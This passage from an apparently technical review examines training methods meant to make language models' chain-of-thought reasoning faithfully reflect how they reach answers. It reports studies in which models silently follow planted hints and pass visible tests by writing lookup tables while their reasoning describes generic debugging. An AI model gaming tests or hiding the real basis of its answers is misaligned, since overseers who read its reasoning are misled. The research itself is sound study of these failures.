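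All these interventions happen after the encoder has processed the image, so they cannot reveal a shortcut in the encoder itself. Suppose women smile more often than men in the training photographs, and the encoder partly infers AU12 from long hair. Setting z₁₂ to zero still lowers the happiness score, as the graph requires, so FACR's losses do not reveal the shortcut. To find it, a researcher would have to change the hair in the image and keep the face the same. Huynh and colleagues leave image edits to future work. The software behind the animated faces from Snoek's team could provide one way to edit the units themselves, since it controls each unit separately and rules out anatomically impossible movements.

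## Chain-of-thought models: changing hints and reasoning steps during training

A large language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers a question. This text serves as the model's rationale. Unlike the predictor in the select-then-predict design, a language model still receives the whole prompt when it produces the answer, so the answer may not depend on the reasoning. A training method can therefore intervene on either a misleading cue in the prompt or the reasoning itself.

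### Two routes from the prompt to the answer

Let X be the prompt, R the reasoning and Y the answer. *From Observation to Intervention* contrasts two causal graphs. In the first, X → R → Y, the model works out the answer in its reasoning. In the second, the model gets the answer directly from X, and R is a justification that depends on both X and Y. The reasoning still comes first in the text but doesn't influence the answer. The two graphs are observationally equivalent, so nobody can tell them apart by reading transcripts.

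The intervention do(R = r), which replaces the reasoning with other text r, does separate them. Suppose a question has options A and B, and the prompt includes a remark that a professor favours B. The model writes reasoning that supports B and answers B, but without the remark it would write reasoning that supports A and answer A. The next table shows its answer after three changes.

| Change | Held fixed | Answer if it follows the reasoning | Answer if it bypasses the reasoning |
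|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the remark and let the model reason again | The question | A | A |
| Delete the remark but keep the old reasoning | The question and the argument for B | B | A |
| Keep the remark but insert an argument for A | The whole prompt | A | B |

The first change shows only that the remark affects the answer, while the other two show which route that influence takes. Real models probably use both routes, so the answer would change in only some cases.

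Training methods of this kind go back several years. *SCOTT* (2023) distilled a larger model's reasoning into a smaller one, aiming to make the smaller model's answers consistent with its reasoning. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) used GPT-4 to write altered problems and reasoning, and measured separately how each affects the answer. It also introduced FRODO, a method that trains models on counterfactual reasoning.

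### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use the first change in the table. They add a cue to a question, such as a professor's opinion, a fake answer key or a comment that marks one option as correct. The cue points to the wrong option 80% of the time. They run the model on the question with and without the cue. On MMLU, a set of exam questions that they cut down to two options each, the training cues changed the answer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in 35% of cases. The model gave different answers 4% of the time when asked the same question twice without a cue.

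A second language model, the simulator, receives the question with the cue, the first model's reasoning and its answer, and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. The simulator also makes this prediction without seeing the reasoning, and comparing the two predictions shows whether the reasoning helped. The table gives the four main cases. It assumes that the simulator, when it doesn't see the reasoning, predicts that the cue makes no difference, which is usually what happens.

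| Model's answer without the cue | What the reasoning says | Prediction with the reasoning | Prediction without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | The cue decided the answer | Right | Wrong |
| Different | Nothing about the cue | Wrong | Wrong |
| The same | The cue made no difference | Right | Right |
| The same | The cue decided the answer | Wrong | Right |

When the prediction with the reasoning is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning, with up to ten attempts to make the simulator right. Training then minimises

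−w · log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 · w · log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x)),

where x is the prompt, r⁺ and y⁺ are reasoning and an answer that led to a right prediction, and r⁻ and y⁻ are a pair that led to a wrong one. The weight w is 5 when the reasoning made the difference between a right and a wrong prediction, as in the first and last rows. The simulator only supplies these verdicts, and no gradient passes through it.

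The rewritten reasoning must end in the same answer as the original. If the cue had flipped the answer, the rewriter first argues for the answer the model gives without the cue, then names the cue as the reason for changing it. Training therefore teaches the model to mention the shortcut but doesn't teach it to stop using it. In one question about how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive, a comment marks "four times as much" as correct. Before training, gpt-oss-120b simply asserted that this was the correct answer. After training, it worked out that the force would double and said the marked answer "seems wrong physically", but still gave the marked answer because of the comment.

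A higher weight also makes the model follow cues more often, because every example in the first row of the table ends in the answer that the cue suggests. Hase and Potts chose 5 because it kept the rate at which large models follow cues roughly constant. A lower weight could both improve the simulator's predictions and make the model follow cues less often. Hase and Potts take no position on whether a model should defer to a professor, but someone who wanted to remove the shortcut would have reason to choose a lower weight.

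The method also does not show which of the two graphs describes the model. The simulator predicts the effect of deleting the cue, so reasoning that reports this effect passes the test whether or not it influences the answer.

### Results by type of cue

On SNLI, the sentence-pair data set, the simulator detected 12% of the answers that a cue had changed before training and 87% afterwards. It wrongly reported an influence in fewer than 3% of the other cases. Hase and Potts combine the two kinds of accuracy into a geometric mean, so a simulator that never reports an influence scores zero. These are the scores for Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, on MMLU:

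| Type of cue | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| In favour of an option, used in training | 34% | 72% |
| In favour of an option, not used in training | 35% | 70% |
| Against an option, used in training | 53% | 57% |

The cues in the second row include an appeal to the model's own earlier answer, a memory from school and a message from a Ouija board. The improvement on these is good evidence that the model learned something more general than six stock admissions. But training barely helped with cues against an option, such as a comment that marks it as incorrect. The model fitted its training examples of this type perfectly but failed to do the same on new questions. Hase and Potts connect this to language models' trouble with negation.

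Explaining the test to Qwen3-235B in the prompt raised its score by 11.1 points, while training raised it by 35.9. Rewriting also worked better than reinforcement learning alone, which rewards the model's own attempts. With gpt-oss-120b, rewriting reached a score of 78% after two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten hours to reach the same score. On unfamiliar cues, rewriting reached 81% and reinforcement learning levelled off at about 67%. Training with rewriting usually lowered accuracy on the questions by one or two points.

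The method works less well when the model cannot guess what it needs to explain. Hase and Potts put the cue only in the second version of the question, so the reasoning had to describe the effect of a cue the model had not seen. The model ended up guessing which cue to discuss. They also trained on pairs of related questions written by a language model, for example with "most" changed to "least". The simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points on SNLI and not at all on MMLU. On two other data sets, the gain came from more predictable answers rather than more informative reasoning. Training on cues did not help with these question pairs, so a developer would probably have to anticipate the kinds of shortcut that matter.

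### Learning to copy a hint

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, measure separately whether a model follows a hint and whether it mentions the hint. They trained the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 language model on multiplication and division problems. Each prompt included a guess from a Stanford professor, which was right 75% of the time. They used a version of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. They rewarded only correct answers.

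Overall accuracy is

0.75 · (accuracy with right hints) + 0.25 · (accuracy with wrong hints).

A model can score 75% either by copying every hint or by ignoring the hints and calculating correctly three quarters of the time. With ordinary training, accuracy levelled off near 75%. The model followed wrong hints more and more often, but its reasoning rarely contained the hinted number. The reward did not encourage the model to mention the hint, because copying a correct hint earns the same reward whether or not the reasoning mentions it.

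Jia and colleagues want information from the prompt to reach the answer through the reasoning. They tried four changes to the training update. The model writes its responses and collects its rewards as usual, and the changes apply only when the method adjusts the weights:

- **Update mask.** The method hides the prompt from the answer, so that the answer's tokens can attend only to the reasoning and to each other. Attention is the mechanism by which each position in a text gathers information from earlier ones.
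- **Gradient mask.** The answer can still attend to the prompt, but a stop-gradient on this connection keeps training from strengthening it.
- **CoT Gradient.** The model computes everything as usual, but its weights learn only from their use at the positions of the reasoning.
- **FACT.** The method shifts the prompt's internal vectors slightly, in a direction that increases the loss, and trains on the result. This makes it harder to rely on details of the prompt.

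The two masks do not completely isolate the answer. The reasoning tokens still attend to the prompt, so their internal vectors can carry the hinted number to the answer even if the written text never mentions it. GREA has the same kind of leakage.

All four changes made the hinted number appear in the reasoning much more often. This measure is generous, because a model that ignores a right hint and calculates the correct result also writes the hinted number. A second test avoids the problem. Jia and colleagues changed the hint either in the prompt or in the reasoning, and measured how far each change shifted the probabilities of the answers. If the shifts are K_X and K_R, the score is

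(K_R − K_X) / (K_R + K_X).

For example, shifts of 0.1 for the prompt and 0.9 for the reasoning give a score of 0.8. With ordinary training, the score became increasingly negative, meaning the answer depended more and more on the prompt. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the score stayed near zero or above. FACT also improved the score, though less consistently.

A model can score positively and still use the shortcut. If it copies the hint into its reasoning and then into its answer, it follows X → R → Y perfectly but is wrong whenever the professor's hint is wrong. Most of the four methods levelled off near 75% overall accuracy. Only CoT Gradient was substantially more accurate than ordinary training when the hint was wrong.

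### Shortcuts that become visible but remain

In a second task, Jia and colleagues gave a larger Gemma model faulty programs with some tests and rewarded it for passing them. A model can pass by writing a lookup table that returns the expected output for each test input. With every training method, the pass rate approached 100% on the visible tests but stayed at about 32% on hidden ones, and lookup tables became more common. After ordinary training, the reasoning described generic debugging and almost never mentioned the table. The table appeared in the reasoning far more often with CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT, but not with the gradient mask.

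The gradient mask probably failed because the answer tokens still had direct access to the visible tests in the prompt, and training could adjust other parts of the network to use them. The update mask blocks that access during the update.

In the third experiment, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary mathematics problems and inserted wrong hints only in the test. Models trained with CoT Gradient and with ordinary training followed the hints about equally often. But as ordinary training continued, the model mentioned the hints less and less when it followed them, while with CoT Gradient explicit mentions remained stable. Without hints, the two methods produced equally accurate models. The masks required too much computation to test at this model size, because the computation grows with the square of the text's length.

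| Task | Use of the shortcut with CoT Gradient | Visibility of the shortcut with CoT Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with hints | Probably lower than with ordinary training | Higher |
| Program repair | Still common | Much higher |
| Mathematics with hints only in the test | About the same | Higher |

Someone who reads the reasoning to catch misbehaviour benefits in all three cases, but a user who needs a working program benefits only if someone reads the reasoning and rejects the lookup table.

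### Rewarding a change in the answer

Other methods change the reasoning and reward the model if its answer changes too. FACR uses the same sensitivity signal, but applies it to muscle movements rather than to text the model has written. *Causal Consistency Regularization* (2025) swaps an operator in the reasoning, such as a plus for a minus, and trains the model to change its distribution over answers in response. For stories and conversations, the operators are words such as "because" and "then", or phrases such as "I disagree". The paper acknowledges that one swap may not invalidate a long argument, especially if the error comes early.

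Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, delete one sentence of the reasoning at a time, keeping the others. They call a step necessary if the answer changes without it. When the task was to classify short film-review excerpts as positive or negative, 0.1% of GPT-5.4's steps were necessary, compared with 88.3% of o4-mini's. They conclude that o4-mini's answers depend on its reasoning but GPT-5.4's do not.

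The figures for o4-mini are hard to believe, though. When Basu and Chakraborty gave it a single step at a time, it returned its original answer in only 1.6% of cases. Random guessing between two options would match the original answer about half the time, so many of the "changed" answers were probably missing or unusable rather than reversed. A reward for any change would also reward those failures.

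A low figure is also ambiguous, because repeated evidence can make every step look unnecessary, as it does for words in causal rationalization. Two independent lines of reasoning are enough to cause this, since deleting any one step leaves the other line intact. Basu and Chakraborty overestimate the number needed when they argue that redundancy could explain GPT-5.4's result only if the model had about 1,000 such lines.

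Their training method deletes a random step and rewards the model if the answer changes. They tested it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 200 grade-school math problems, and call the results preliminary. The average reward was −0.141, compared with −0.343 for both ordinary reinforcement learning and their adaptation of causal consistency regularization. The adaptation deleted steps instead of swapping operators. But they do not report how often deleting a step changed the answer after training, so the comparison does not show that the reasoning became more necessary to the answer.

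Another number suggests that it did not. A second version of the method, with an average reward of −0.129, tracks the quantity

V = average KL(P(Y | X, R), P(Y | X, R without one step))

and is supposed to intervene if V falls below −0.05. A Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, so this safeguard can never take effect. During training V stayed at 0.0000035, which means that deleting a step had almost no effect on the answer.

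### What stays fixed when a step changes

Changing one step raises the question of what to do with the steps that follow. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an example in which someone has five apples and buys three more. The researchers change the step "5 + 3 = 8" to "5 + 7 = 12", although the problem still mentions three apples. The model may then do one of three things:

- continue with 8 as if nothing had happened
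- point out that the problem mentions three apples, not seven, and correct the total to 8
- continue with 12.

Suppose the original reasoning had another step, in which the person gives away two apples and has six left. If the researchers keep that step, the model can read off "six" and ignore the altered sum. An unchanged answer would then show only that the model used the later step. If they delete the later step and let the model continue, it may correct the mistake, so neither procedure completely isolates the effect of the altered step.

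*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) reverses the first reasoning step of an agent based on GPT-4o, lets the agent continue, and compares the new final answer with the original. The answer stayed practically the same in 96% of cases on scientific questions and 92% on general knowledge, but only 20% on mathematics. These results come from just 30 examples. In one, the altered step denied that humans cause climate change, and the agent still reached almost exactly its original conclusion.

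Khanzadeh counts such cases as unfaithful, but notes that the agent often notices the contradiction in a later step and corrects it. If the correction appears in the text, the reasoning does explain the answer. Khanzadeh also proposes using the score as a training reward. This would teach the agent to accept the false premise and abandon a correct conclusion.

The conflict arises because the altered step contradicts the prompt. A language model can compare its reasoning with the original problem, and the best answer to the apple problem is still 8. Rewarding a changed answer trains the model to follow the altered reasoning over the prompt.

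### Moving the reasoning to a new problem

*From Observation to Intervention* avoids this conflict by changing the problem along with the reasoning. Its method, ECI2D, turns a written solution into a short computer program, replaces the numbers with those of a similar problem, and runs the program, which should give the right answer to the new problem. ECI2D normally tries three similar problems and keeps the solution if enough of the results are right.

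The method selects worked examples to put in the prompt and does not train the model. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the hardest version of GSM-Symbolic, a set of altered grade-school problems, was 65.3% with these examples and 58.1% with examples selected only for their correct final answers. When the latter also included programs, accuracy was 62.1%, so more than half of the gain came from the program format and the rest from the test. Accuracy also depended on the number of similar problems. With five instead of three, it fell to 56.3%, lower than without the test.

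The program runs outside the model, so the test shows whether the reasoning is valid for similar problems, but not whether the model used it. A correct justification would pass even if the model had reached its answer another way. The paper describes success on similar problems as necessary but not sufficient for faithful reasoning.

### When a model should resist its own reasoning

*Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that more sensitivity is not always better. Its method, ACT, trains language-model agents, for example to carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation. At each step, the model sees an expert's action and an alternative it proposed itself, in random order. It writes its reasoning and then chooses one. The reward depends almost entirely on whether it picks the expert's action, and no part of the reward evaluates the reasoning.

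The researchers then tested Qwen3-8B on 400 new pairs of actions. In one condition they inserted plausible but wrong reasoning in favour of the worse action, as if the model had written it, and asked only for the final choice. The model had never received such reasoning in training.

| Condition | Before ACT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Own reasoning: right choice | 45.0% | 86.5% |
| No reasoning: right choice | 46.3% | 80.8% |
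| Wrong reasoning inserted: right choice | 2.3% | 50.8% |
| Wrong reasoning inserted: choice follows it | 81.8% | 28.3% |

Before training, the model was highly sensitive to its reasoning, so it would score well on a reward like the one Basu and Chakraborty propose. But it chose no better with its own reasoning than without it. After training, the model followed the wrong reasoning much less often, and its own reasoning improved its choices by almost six points. The wrong reasoning still lowered accuracy by about 36 points, so the trained model still used the text. It had also learned to recognise good actions directly from the prompt, which probably explains most of its resistance to wrong reasoning.

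Other results also suggest that sensitivity and good reasoning do not always occur together. Basu and Chakraborty found that, among 11 models, those with more necessary steps tended to give in more often to a user's mistaken opinion, although the correlation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09). Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, yet hiding the reasoning shifted Qwen's answers less than DeepSeek's.

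Resistance can mislead anyone who relies on the reasoning to understand the model. In the ACT test, the model could not add a correction, so every time it resisted, its choice contradicted the text above it. In the apple example, ignoring the altered step and openly correcting it both lead to 8, but a reader can see why only if the model writes the correction. A reward that depends only on whether the final answer changes gives both responses the same score. To favour the correction, a training method would have to let the model continue after the altered step and evaluate what it writes.
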